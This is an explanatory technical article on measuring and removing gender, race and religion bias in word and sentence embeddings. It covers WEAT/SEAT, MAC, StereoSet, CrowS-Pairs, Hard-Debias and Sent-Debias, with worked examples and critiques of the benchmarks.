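# Removing gender, race and religion bias from contextual sentence embeddings by subspace projection

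## Social bias in sentence embeddings and how it is measured

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a sentence. Software for search, classification and recommendation compares these lists instead of the sentences themselves, since sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. Language models learn their embeddings from huge collections of human writing, which contain stereotypes. As a result, the embeddings may place sentences about women closer to sentences about family life and sentences about men closer to sentences about careers.

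Since 2016, researchers have tried to remove such associations using linear algebra. They look for the few directions in which the embeddings for different social groups differ, and subtract the part of each embedding that lies along them. The best-known version for whole sentences is Sent-Debias, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2020. To judge whether such a method works, readers need to know what it subtracts and how researchers measure bias before and after.

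### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the encoder that appears most often in this research. It splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a token's new vector from its old one and a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors. The final vector for "bank" in "she sat on the river bank" therefore depends partly on "river", and it differs from the vector for "bank" in "the bank refused the loan". Vectors that depend on the surrounding words are called contextual embeddings. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe store one fixed vector per word.

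The number of coordinates in a vector is the model's hidden size, D. It is 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

This procedure yields one vector per token, but a sentence needs a single vector. There are two common ways to get it. BERT puts a special marker token at the front of every input, and the final vector of that marker can stand for the whole sentence. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, take this route for BERT. The alternative is to average the final vectors of all T tokens:

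x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) average in this way when they encode job applicants' biographies. The two methods give different vectors for the same sentence in the same model, so a bias score obtained with one may not hold for the other.

To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

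cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add up) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. Cosines from different models are not directly comparable. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared the biographies of men and women in the same profession and found an average cosine of 0.38 in one multilingual model, LaBSE, and 0.78 in another, E5-base. Yadav warns against reading this gap as a difference in bias, because some models place all their vectors within a narrow cone, which makes the cosine high for every pair.

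### Directions, subspaces and projection

Suppose a model represented each sentence as a point with only two coordinates, and placed "He is a nurse" at (5, 5) and "She is a nurse" at (2, 1). The arrow from the second point to the first is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the arrow by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector, meaning an arrow of length 1. A direction is a unit vector like v, which specifies which way to go but not how far.

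The multiples of v form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. A space with 768 coordinates also contains larger subspaces. Any k unit vectors v₁ to v_k at right angles to one another span a subspace of k dimensions. When researchers take these directions to carry information about a social category, the subspace is called an attribute subspace.

Orthogonal projection, as this literature uses it, removes that subspace from a vector. The inner product ⟨x, v⟩ measures how far x reaches along v. For the "he" sentence it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and for the "she" sentence 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 7v from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting 2v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6) as well. On the graph paper, both points have slid parallel to v until they reached the line that crosses v at right angles, and they have landed on the same spot. In general:

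x′ = x − ⟨x, v₁⟩v₁ − … − ⟨x, v_k⟩v_k

Real sentence pairs do not all differ in exactly the same direction. Suppose that a second pair, "He is a priest" and "She is a priest", differs by the arrow (3, 3), which points in a slightly different direction from the first pair's difference. Removing v shrinks the second difference from a length of 4.2 to 0.6 but does not eliminate it. Removing v also deletes any other information that varies along it, including information that is useful.

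Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a compromise direction for many pairs at once. The researcher starts from sets of words or sentences that match except for the group they name. The words that differ, such as he/she or church/mosque/synagogue, are the bias-attribute words. The researcher first subtracts each set's mean from its members. The nurse pair has mean (3.5, 3), so its centred vectors are (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). Centring removes what the sentences share (nursing), leaving the difference between them. PCA then takes the centred vectors z from all the sets together and finds the unit vector v₁ that makes the sum of ⟨z, v₁⟩² as large as possible. The second component, v₂, does the same among directions at right angles to v₁, and so on. The researcher keeps the first k components.

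PCA returns the directions of greatest variation in whatever vectors it is given, so the result is a "gender subspace" only because of the words chosen.

### What "bias" means in this literature

In most work on embeddings, bias means a stereotyped association, in which the vectors for one group lie systematically closer to some concept than the vectors for another group. This is narrower than the everyday sense of bias. Group information alone does not count as bias, since an encoder that gave "he" and "she" identical vectors would represent English poorly.

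An association between vectors harms people only when a system acts on it, for example in a decision about someone's job. Critics have long complained that papers measure bias without specifying who is harmed and why. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) accepts this criticism and offers its scores only as a screening tool, without claiming that they predict harm.

Still, there are plausible routes from one to the other. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, name web search and automatic summarisation. Search is easier to trace because search systems often pick the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with the query's. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied chatbots that retrieve a document this way before answering. They asked questions whose answer could equally be a man or a woman, such as who is a famous athlete. On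 a scale from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women), the documents retrieved by the unaltered embedding model scored −0.25. The team then fine-tuned 20 versions of the embedding model with different gender leanings and connected each to six language models. The gender skew of the answers rose linearly with that of the retrieved documents. This is good evidence that the embedding matters, although the skew is in which people a system mentions and need not involve a stereotype.

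Hiring is the other obvious case, since recruitment software embeds CVs and job advertisements, then ranks or scores candidates from the vectors. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested whether deleting names, pronouns and titles from the text first would hide an applicant's gender, using 24,000 synthetic CVs and nine embedding models. A classifier using the original biographies and a few other CV features identified gender 97% to more than 99% of the time. After the deletions it was still right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other words in a biography evidently indicate gender too, which is a reason to work on the vectors and not just on the text.

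### WEAT and SEAT

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how fast they sort words into pairs of categories. In that paper, word vectors learned from web text by a purely statistical method reproduced a range of the biases known from human subjects.

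May and colleagues extended the test to sentences and called it the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into deliberately bland templates ("This is Katie.", "That is happy."), encode the resulting sentences and apply the same formula as before. Let X and Y be sentences about two social groups, and A and B sentences about two concepts, say career and family. (Papers differ on which of these to call "targets" and which "attributes".) Each sentence w in X or Y gets an association score:

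s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the gap between the groups in units of standard deviation:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an invented example with two sentences per group.

| Sentence | Mean cosine with career | Mean cosine with family | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is John." | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
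| "Paul is here." | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "This is Amy." | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| "Lisa is here." | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The men's sentences average 0.15 and the women's −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.155, so d = 0.25 / 0.155 ≈ 1.6. This is large, since d can only range from −2 to 2, with 0 meaning no measured association. To test significance, May and colleagues use a permutation test, which reshuffles the sentences between X and Y many times and counts how often the reshuffled gap exceeds the real one.

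Because of the division, d would still be 1.6 if every s in the table were a hundred times smaller. A large effect size therefore indicates a consistent difference between the groups, but the difference in cosines may be tiny.

On the SEAT test that links men's and women's names with career and family, averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.74 and BERT only 0.08. May and colleagues caution that this does not show BERT is nearly free of this bias, because their test can reveal bias but a null result does not establish its absence. Their results also varied between similar tests. One would expect a model that associates men with mathematics and women with the arts to do much the same for science and the arts, but BERT's p-value was 0.00001 on the mathematics test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, an early model from OpenAI, the p-values were 0.89 and 0.0001. Results that differ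 this much between near-synonyms may not generalize to words outside the test. May and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity for these encoders.

A model that shows no significant bias on SEAT can still show bias on another test. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran six gender versions of SEAT on the small version of GPT-2 and found no significant association in any of them. But on StereoSet, which tests a model's word predictions, the same model chose the gender stereotype 62.65% of the time.

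### MAC

WEAT compares two groups, which suits he/she but not a set of three religions. For such cases, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, proposed a score they call mean average cosine similarity, or MAC. The name misleads, because the formula averages cosine *distances*:

MAC = average of [1 − cos(t, a)]

The average covers every group word t (church, mosque, synagogue) and every word a in each set of stereotyped concepts, weighting each set equally. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, MAC lies between 0 and 2. The target is 1, where the group words are, on average, at right angles to the concepts.

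MAC's weakness is that it averages across groups. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) notes that MAC uses direct associations and never contrasts one group with another. Suppose "mosque" has a cosine of 0.5 with a set of words about violence and "church" has −0.5. The distances are 0.5 and 1.5, so MAC is 1, a perfect score, even though the two words have opposite associations with violence. If both words had a cosine of 0.4, MAC would be 0.6, which suggests bias although the groups do not differ.

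Cosine-based bias scores can also change because the overall distribution of embeddings has changed shape, with no particular change in how the model treats men and women. Yadav measured how a certain kind of fine-tuning changed the cosine between men's and women's biographies, then repeated the analysis after centring all the embeddings, and again after removing their top principal components. The measured change was unstable and in some cases reversed sign. Debiasing by projection also removes components, so it can affect these scores in the same way.

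### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Two other benchmarks avoid cosines and look at the probabilities a language model assigns to words. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, paid American crowdworkers to write 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. A typical item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotype), "determined" (anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). A second type of item asks for a whole follow-up sentence in place of a word. The option with the higher probability counts as the one the model prefers, and two percentages follow:

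- The stereotype score is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The target is 50%.
- The language-modelling score is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. The target is 100%.

The language-modelling score is needed because a model that picks options at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so a debiasing method could appear to succeed by ruining the model. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores into one, icat = language-modelling score × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50, where ss is the stereotype score. A model with a language-modelling score of 85 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 85 × 40 / 50 = 68, and the random model gets 50. Even a competent model can reach a stereotype score of 50% by strongly favouring the stereotype on half the items and the anti-stereotype on the other half.

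CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words that identify a group. One pair compares "John ran into his old football friend" with the same sentence about Shaniqua. A model might give the first sentence a higher probability just because "John" is more common in training text. To guard against this, the scoring leaves the differing words visible, hides each shared word in turn, and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, and the target is 50%. BERT-base scored 60.5% overall, 58.1% on race, 58.0% on gender and 71.4% on religion.

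Meade and colleagues later scored the differing words instead, as StereoSet does, so their CrowS-Pairs results are not comparable with the original ones. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 religion pairs, and a model with no preference would score between roughly 40% and 60% on them about 95% of the time by chance. A religion score of 55% is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. CrowS-Pairs also has no counterpart to StereoSet's language-modelling score.

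The test items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also have flaws. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues catalogued 22 kinds of pitfall in them, from unclear ideas of what a stereotype is to grammatical errors. One StereoSet gender item contrasts a young grandfather with an old one, which tests age rather than gender. A CrowS-Pairs nationality item replaces "the Middle East" with "the Canada", and any competent model will give the second sentence a lower probability because it is ungrammatical. Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers check samples of both datasets, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items passed, compared with 62% of the StereoSet items.

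### Do the measures agree?

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs agree only weakly on which models show more gender bias. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used both to rank BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and several debiased versions. The rank correlation was 0.325, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, and it was not statistically significant. Repairing or discarding faulty items raised it to 0.447. The datasets also cover different kinds of stereotype, since StereoSet's gender items mostly concern personality traits and those in CrowS-Pairs mostly concern behaviour. Balancing the two datasets across such categories raised the correlation to 0.667. The disagreement therefore comes partly from faulty items and partly from the different kinds of gender stereotype each dataset tests. For either reason, a debiasing method may lower one score without changing the other.

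Measured bias also depends on how the question is framed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) turned StereoSet items into questions for ten recent language models. In one format the model judged a single sentence with yes or no, and in the other it had to choose between the stereotype and the anti-stereotype. With the same models and content, measured gender bias was 0.12 to 0.34 higher in the forced choice, on a scale from 0 (parity) to 1 (complete one-sidedness).

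Newer tests that examine only a model's answers can also give conflicting results. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten such audits to ten leading models. Eight audits detected occupational gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The ten did not include SEAT, StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, which are intrinsic measures. Intrinsic measures test a model or its vectors directly, whereas downstream measures test decisions in a task built on them. On intrinsic measures, Guey and colleagues cite Delobelle and colleagues (2022), who found that embedding-based scores correlate poorly with one another and with downstream behaviour.

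Researchers still use the three older benchmarks, partly so they can compare their results with earlier ones. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses all three to evaluate gender, race and religion bias. It keeps CrowS-Pairs, despite its acknowledged noise, because other researchers still use it.

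## The first projections: gender, race and religion in word vectors

Researchers first tried projection on the fixed word vectors of word2vec and GloVe. Because these vectors do not change with context, researchers can correct the whole vocabulary once and save the result. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this for gender in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles.

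In those vectors, the arrow from "woman" to "man" is roughly parallel to the arrow from "queen" to "king", which lets a program solve analogies by subtracting vectors. The arrow from "homemaker" to "computer programmer" is also roughly parallel to them. The team ranked occupations by their position between "he" and "she", and this ranking correlated at 0.51 with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. GloVe vectors trained on web pages ranked the occupations similarly (a correlation of 0.81), so the bias was not limited to Google News.

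### One direction for gender

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because a word like "man" also occurs in phrases such as "oh man!" and "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They centred each pair on its own mean, as with the nurse sentences in the previous section, and ran PCA on the result.

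The first component explained far more of the variance than any other. Because the first component always explains the most, they repeated the analysis with ten random vectors, and the variance explained fell gradually from one component to the next. They kept the first component, g, as the gender direction and used it to define direct bias, the average absolute value of the cosine between g and words that ought to be neutral. Direct bias was 0.08 for 327 occupations.

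### Neutralize and equalize

The removal method, which later papers call Hard-Debias, leaves gender in words that ought to keep it, such as "grandmother". Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier to find more, which brought the total to 6,449 out of three million. They treated the rest as neutral.

The "neutralize" step subtracts each neutral word's component in the bias subspace and rescales what remains to length 1:

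w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖, where w_B is that component

A neutralized word can still lie closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words differ in other ways besides g. The "equalize" step deals with this. It takes the mean μ of a matched set and deletes the mean's own component in the subspace, which leaves a vector ν. Every member of the set then gets the same ν outside the subspace. Inside the subspace, the members keep their directions from the mean, scaled so that each vector has length 1:

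w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

In an invented example with three coordinates, the first coordinate is the gender direction, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "babysit" is (0.28, 0.96, 0). Neutralizing "babysit" gives (0, 0.96, 0), which is rescaled to (0, 1, 0). The mean of "grandmother" and "grandfather" is (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), so ν is (0, 0.7, 0.4). Equalizing moves "grandmother" to (0.59, 0.7, 0.4) and "grandfather" to (−0.59, 0.7, 0.4).

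| Stage | Cosine of "babysit" with "grandmother" | Cosine of "babysit" with "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| After neutralizing | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After equalizing as well | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Equalizing can remove useful distinctions between words. Suppose the third coordinate reflected the legal sense of "grandfather", as in grandfathering a regulation. Equalizing gives half of it to "grandmother". Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this loss and offer a softer version, which reduces the bias component while trying to preserve the original inner products, but it removed less bias.

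To test Hard-Debias, they automatically generated the 150 best she/he analogies and asked crowdworkers to judge them. The share of analogies that a majority of workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100.

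The fall from 19% to 6% overstates how much bias was removed. The program scored each candidate pair by how nearly parallel its difference is to the she/he difference. After equalization, "she" and "he" differ only within the bias subspace, while two neutralized words differ only in directions orthogonal to it, so the cosine between the two differences is exactly zero. A pair like nurse/surgeon therefore drops down the list whatever other associations those words retain. The similarity tests are better evidence, but they measure the vectors' usefulness rather than their bias.

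### From pairs to tuples

Bolukbasi and colleagues saw that race needed attention but left it to future work. Along the direction from "whites" to "minorities", the occupations at the "whites" end included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", and those at the "minorities" end included "butler" and "footballer".

Manzini and colleagues worked on the problem in 2019, using word2vec vectors that they trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. They replaced each pair of words with a tuple that has one word per group. For religion, one tuple is church/synagogue/mosque and another is christian/jew/muslim. For race, the groups are African Americans, Caucasians and Asian Americans, and the words include "black", "caucasian" and "asian". Centring, PCA, neutralizing and equalizing then work as before.

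With three groups, one direction is usually too few. The two centred vectors of a pair are opposites, so they lie on a line, but three centred vectors, which add up to zero, can span a plane. For example, the centred vectors for "christian", "jew" and "muslim" could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of a triangle. Removing the first coordinate leaves "jew" and "muslim" as far apart as before, so both coordinates must be removed to bring all three words together. A tuple of m words can need m − 1 directions, and several tuples that differ in different ways can need more.

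Software packages keep different numbers of components by default. The code released with the paper, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, keeps one (k = 1), although its example command for religion sets k to 2. WEFE, a library for measuring and reducing bias in word vectors, keeps ten. With only ten gender pairs, ten components would capture all the differences between the two words in each pair.

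Manzini and colleagues tested several values of k on religion. For each of a list of professions, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards a religion, and correlated this count with how far the profession itself had originally leaned. Removing one direction lowered the correlation for "christian" (from 0.925 to 0.835) and "muslim" (from 0.858 to 0.774) but raised it for "jew" (from 0.767 to 0.795). Removing two lowered it to 0.718 for "jew" and 0.715 for "muslim". Removing a third made almost no difference. So k = 2 did better than k = 1, as expected from the triangle, but the correlations stayed high. Gonen and Goldberg had also found that words with similar gender biases still cluster together after projection.

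### Scores and task results

Hard-Debias raised MAC, an average cosine distance with a target of 1, from 0.623 to 0.700 for gender, from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. All three changes were statistically significant, though the one for race only modestly (p = 0.03). MAC does not compare groups with each other, so these scores cannot show that the groups became more alike.

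In an independent test, *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) extended the religion list to 11 tuples and applied multiclass Hard-Debias to three sets of ready-made vectors. They scored the result with both MAC and WEAT, which, unlike MAC, contrasts groups.

| Vectors | WEAT before | WEAT after | MAC's distance from 1, before | MAC's distance from 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
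| Word2Vec | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| GloVe | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| ConceptNet | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

WEAT fell almost to zero while MAC hardly moved. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that harsh removal may introduce new bias that only MAC detects. A simpler explanation is that Hard-Debias makes the religions more alike but is not designed to move all of them further from words about violence, for example. The WEAT result is also not very surprising, because equalizing places the members of each tuple at the same distance from every neutralized word by construction.

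Schlender and Spanakis also trained a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones and applied it to religious terms. With the original Word2Vec vectors, it was most likely to classify terms for Islam as negative. After Hard-Debias, the three religions received nearly equal scores. Schlender and Spanakis still recommend a different method, conceptor debiasing, which dampens the bias directions instead of deleting them and did well on all their measures.

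Manzini and colleagues tested whether their debiased vectors were still useful for three language tasks: labelling names, labelling parts of speech and splitting sentences into phrases. Replacing the original vectors with the debiased ones lowered the F1 score for parts of speech (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by about 0.010 for gender, 0.012 for race and 0.035 for religion. They report small gains on the other two tasks, but these need caution because adding the reported gain of 0.0103 for religion to the original name-labelling score of 0.9971 gives an impossible F1 above 1. They also call the statistical significance of many of the changes questionable. None of the three tasks involves a decision about a person, so the results don't show whether debiasing reduces harm.

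### The trouble with words for race

English has many word pairs that differ in little except gender, but few such pairs for race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and each word's single vector covers both meanings. "Caucasian" avoids that ambiguity but is much more formal than "black", so the two words also differ in register.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on measuring bias. One published list for Asian people begins "asian, asian, asian, asia, china", and its matched list begins "caucasian, caucasian, white, america". The repetition suggests that the compilers ran out of counterparts. Pairs like asia/america also differ in geography, and PCA picks up that difference along with any racial one.

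First names and surnames are the usual substitute. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, found that the race pairs in earlier work on their method were all names, such as Brad/Darnell and Allison/Aisha, and used a broader list of terms instead. Surnames can fail completely. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction defined by each pair of lists and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far apart the two lists landed. A pair of lists for female and male relatives scored 0.909. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.050, which is unsurprising because both included "Harris" and "Robinson". van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from scratch and also got extremely low scores for the name lists. The asian/caucasian lists scored 0.910, but a high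 score shows only that two lists are far apart, and "china" and "america" would be far apart for reasons other than race.

How the words are paired also matters. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "she" might be matched with "father", the dominant first component disappeared. But when they shuffled pairs of words about social class, the first component explained more variance than it did with the intended pairs. A large first component is therefore weak evidence that PCA has found the intended attribute. Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to compare alternative word lists and check which words lie at the two ends of the direction.

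Manzini and colleagues add that their own lists come from studies of the United States and may not suit other cultures.

### Is gender a linear subspace?

Even with perfect word lists, subtraction can fully remove an attribute only if the attribute lies in a linear subspace. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) point out that Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed this without testing it. The assumption could easily be false. For example, if women's words formed a ring around men's words, the two groups would differ in their distance from the centre, but no single direction would separate them.

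Vargas and Cotterell tested the assumption with kernel PCA. This method applies a function Φ that turns each vector into a longer list of features, which can include curved combinations such as squares and products of the original coordinates. It then runs PCA on the features. A straight direction among the features can correspond to a curve in the original space. The computer never has to write the features out, because a formula called a kernel, κ(w, z), gives the inner product of Φ(w) and Φ(z) directly. After the removal of K components, the inner product of two words becomes

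κ(w, z) − β₁(w)β₁(z) − … − β_K(w)β_K(z)

where β₁(w) measures how far Φ(w) reaches along the first component, and so on. If κ is the ordinary inner product, the procedure finds the same subspace as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. That makes for a clean comparison, in which only the kernel changes. These are the GloVe results, with three non-linear kernels:

| Measure | Original | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
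|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |
| Correlation of professions' neighbours with original bias | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that guesses a word's gender | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.305 |

Two of the non-linear kernels matched the linear method almost exactly, and the Laplace kernel removed less bias. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption for gender, but note that another non-linear method might do better.

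I think the experiment supports the narrower claim that making the subspace nonlinear with these kernels does not help. Even the best versions left a large WEAT effect, and a classifier was still right three-quarters of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Every version also learned gender from matched word pairs, so all the kernels would miss any aspect of gender that such pairs don't show.

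Vargas and Cotterell neutralized every word, including the gendered ones, and found no advantage in adding the equalize step. Plain subtraction therefore does about as well, which is useful for sentences because nobody could list all the gender-neutral ones in advance.

### How many directions does gender take up?

A linear subspace can still have many dimensions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured the size of the gender subspace in GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText, a third kind of fixed word vector. They ran PCA on the differences between the words in each gender pair, then removed the first component, the first two, and so on. In a separate experiment, they removed one component at a time and left the others in place.

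The first component explained about 48% of the variance among the defining pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. This does not mean that 48% of the bias lies along one direction.

Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three sets of vectors, while removing any later component on its own had a negligible effect. The WEAT association declined more slowly, rose at some steps, and followed a different pattern in each set.

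These results are compatible because the two measures look at different parts of a vector. Direct bias is the size of ⟨w, g⟩, a word's component along the gender direction. Subtracting that component makes it zero by definition, so the fall says little about anything else. WEAT compares whole vectors, and the inner product of two whole vectors has two parts:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x, g⟩⟨y, g⟩ + ⟨x⊥, y⊥⟩

Here x⊥ is what remains of x after projection. Removing g deletes the first term and leaves the second.

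Suppose "John" is (0.4, 0.3), "Amy" (−0.4, −0.3), "career" (0.2, 0.5) and "family" (−0.2, −0.5), where the first coordinate is g. John's inner product is 0.23 with "career" and −0.23 with "family", an association of 0.46. Amy's association is −0.46, so the gap between them is 0.92. Deleting the first coordinate takes the direct bias of "career" from 0.2 to 0. But the gap only shrinks to 0.60, because the names and the concepts also line up along the second coordinate. (The example skips the rescaling that turns inner products into cosines.)

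Real names may well behave like this. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns produced different bias subspaces, some of which captured age instead of gender. Vargas and Cotterell's WEAT scores fit the same pattern. After linear removal in GloVe, the career and family test, which originally used first names, still had an effect size of 1.160, while the mathematics and arts test, which uses words like "he" and "sister", fell from 1.162 to 0.144.

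The split also explains how removing a component can raise the WEAT score. The total association is a sum of contributions from many directions, some of them negative, so removing a negative contribution raises the total. Removing a large positive one can make the total negative, as happened in the science and arts test in GloVe, where the score fell from 1.281 to −1.074, nearly as strong an association in the opposite direction.

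Removing more components to reduce the remaining associations also distorts the vectors. Kresin and colleagues found that words moved further from their original positions with each removal, as they must, because every subtraction takes away a little more of the vector. More importantly, words also tended to lose more of their original nearest neighbours, which means that the vectors were losing information about meaning. No single value of k gave the best balance across the different embeddings and measures.

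## Sent-Debias: estimating and removing a subspace for whole sentences

Nobody can list every possible sentence in advance, as they can the words in a vocabulary, so a debiasing method for sentences has to work on text its designers have never seen. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted Hard-Debias for this purpose and called the result Sent-Debias. It estimates an attribute subspace from a large sample of sentences, then subtracts from any new sentence's vector its projection onto that subspace.

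Sent-Debias leaves the encoder unchanged. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining because of the computation it requires. GloVe takes a few hours to train on one machine, while BERT and similar encoders took several weeks on hundreds of machines.

### Choosing words and finding sentences for them

The first step is to choose the bias-attribute words. For gender, the team used the same ten pairs as Bolukbasi and colleagues, such as he/she and John/Mary. For religion, they used six triples: two for believers (such as jews/christians/muslims) and one each for scriptures, places of worship, clergy and the names of the religions. They did not test race, which Meade and colleagues later added using triples such as africa/america/china. These words differ in geography as well as race.

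The second step puts the words into sentences. Liang and colleagues took sentences from five collections of text instead of using bland templates like those in SEAT ("This is ...", "I am a ..."). They searched for sentences that already contained one of the words, then copied each sentence with the word swapped for its counterparts. For example, a film review that mentions "his fans" gets a copy with "her fans", and a Wikipedia sentence about Jewish history gets two copies, one about Christian history and one about Muslim history.

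| Collection | Content | Average sentence length in words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (first 10%) | Wikipedia articles | 24.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Film reviews | 19.2 |
| POM | Spoken reviews on video | 16.0 |
| Reddit | Posts on politics, electronics and relationships | 13.6 |
| MELD | Dialogue from the television series *Friends* | 8.1 |

Liang and colleagues deliberately use varied sentences. They hypothesize that a single gender subspace exists across all sentences. If so, the difference between the embeddings of "The boy is coding" and "The girl is coding" should point in roughly the same direction as the difference between those of "The boys at the playground" and "The girls at the playground". Each pair also differs in ways specific to its sentences, but these differences should matter less as the number and variety of pairs grow.

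Automatic swapping can produce flawed sentences. The gender list pairs "his" with "her" but has no entry for "him", so a mechanical swap turns "I met her" into "I met his". It also turns "He asked them to help him" into "She asked them to help him", where "him" now seems to refer to someone else. Swapping religious words can produce grammatical sentences that make little sense, such as one about an imam hearing confession. The vectors in such a pair differ partly because one sentence is odd, and PCA cannot separate the oddness from the gender or religion. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), which applied the procedure to Dutch, gives an example without these problems: "She is the best friend of Obama" becomes "He is the best friend of Obama".

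### From sentence vectors to a subspace

In the third step, the encoder turns all the sentences into vectors, and PCA finds the main directions in which the centred vectors vary. For BERT-base, Liang and colleagues used the "pooled output", the marker token's final vector after it has passed through one more small layer. Meade and colleagues later averaged all the tokens' final vectors instead. A subspace estimated from one kind of sentence vector does not fit the other.

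Liang and colleagues also tested ELMo, an encoder from 2018 that reads text with recurrent networks. They averaged its word vectors to estimate the gender direction, but then subtracted that direction from each word's vector separately. The two operations fit together because projection is linear. For a sentence with T word vectors h₁ to h_T and average x,

average of (h_t − ⟨h_t, v⟩v) = x − ⟨x, v⟩v

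so cleaning every word also cleans the average.

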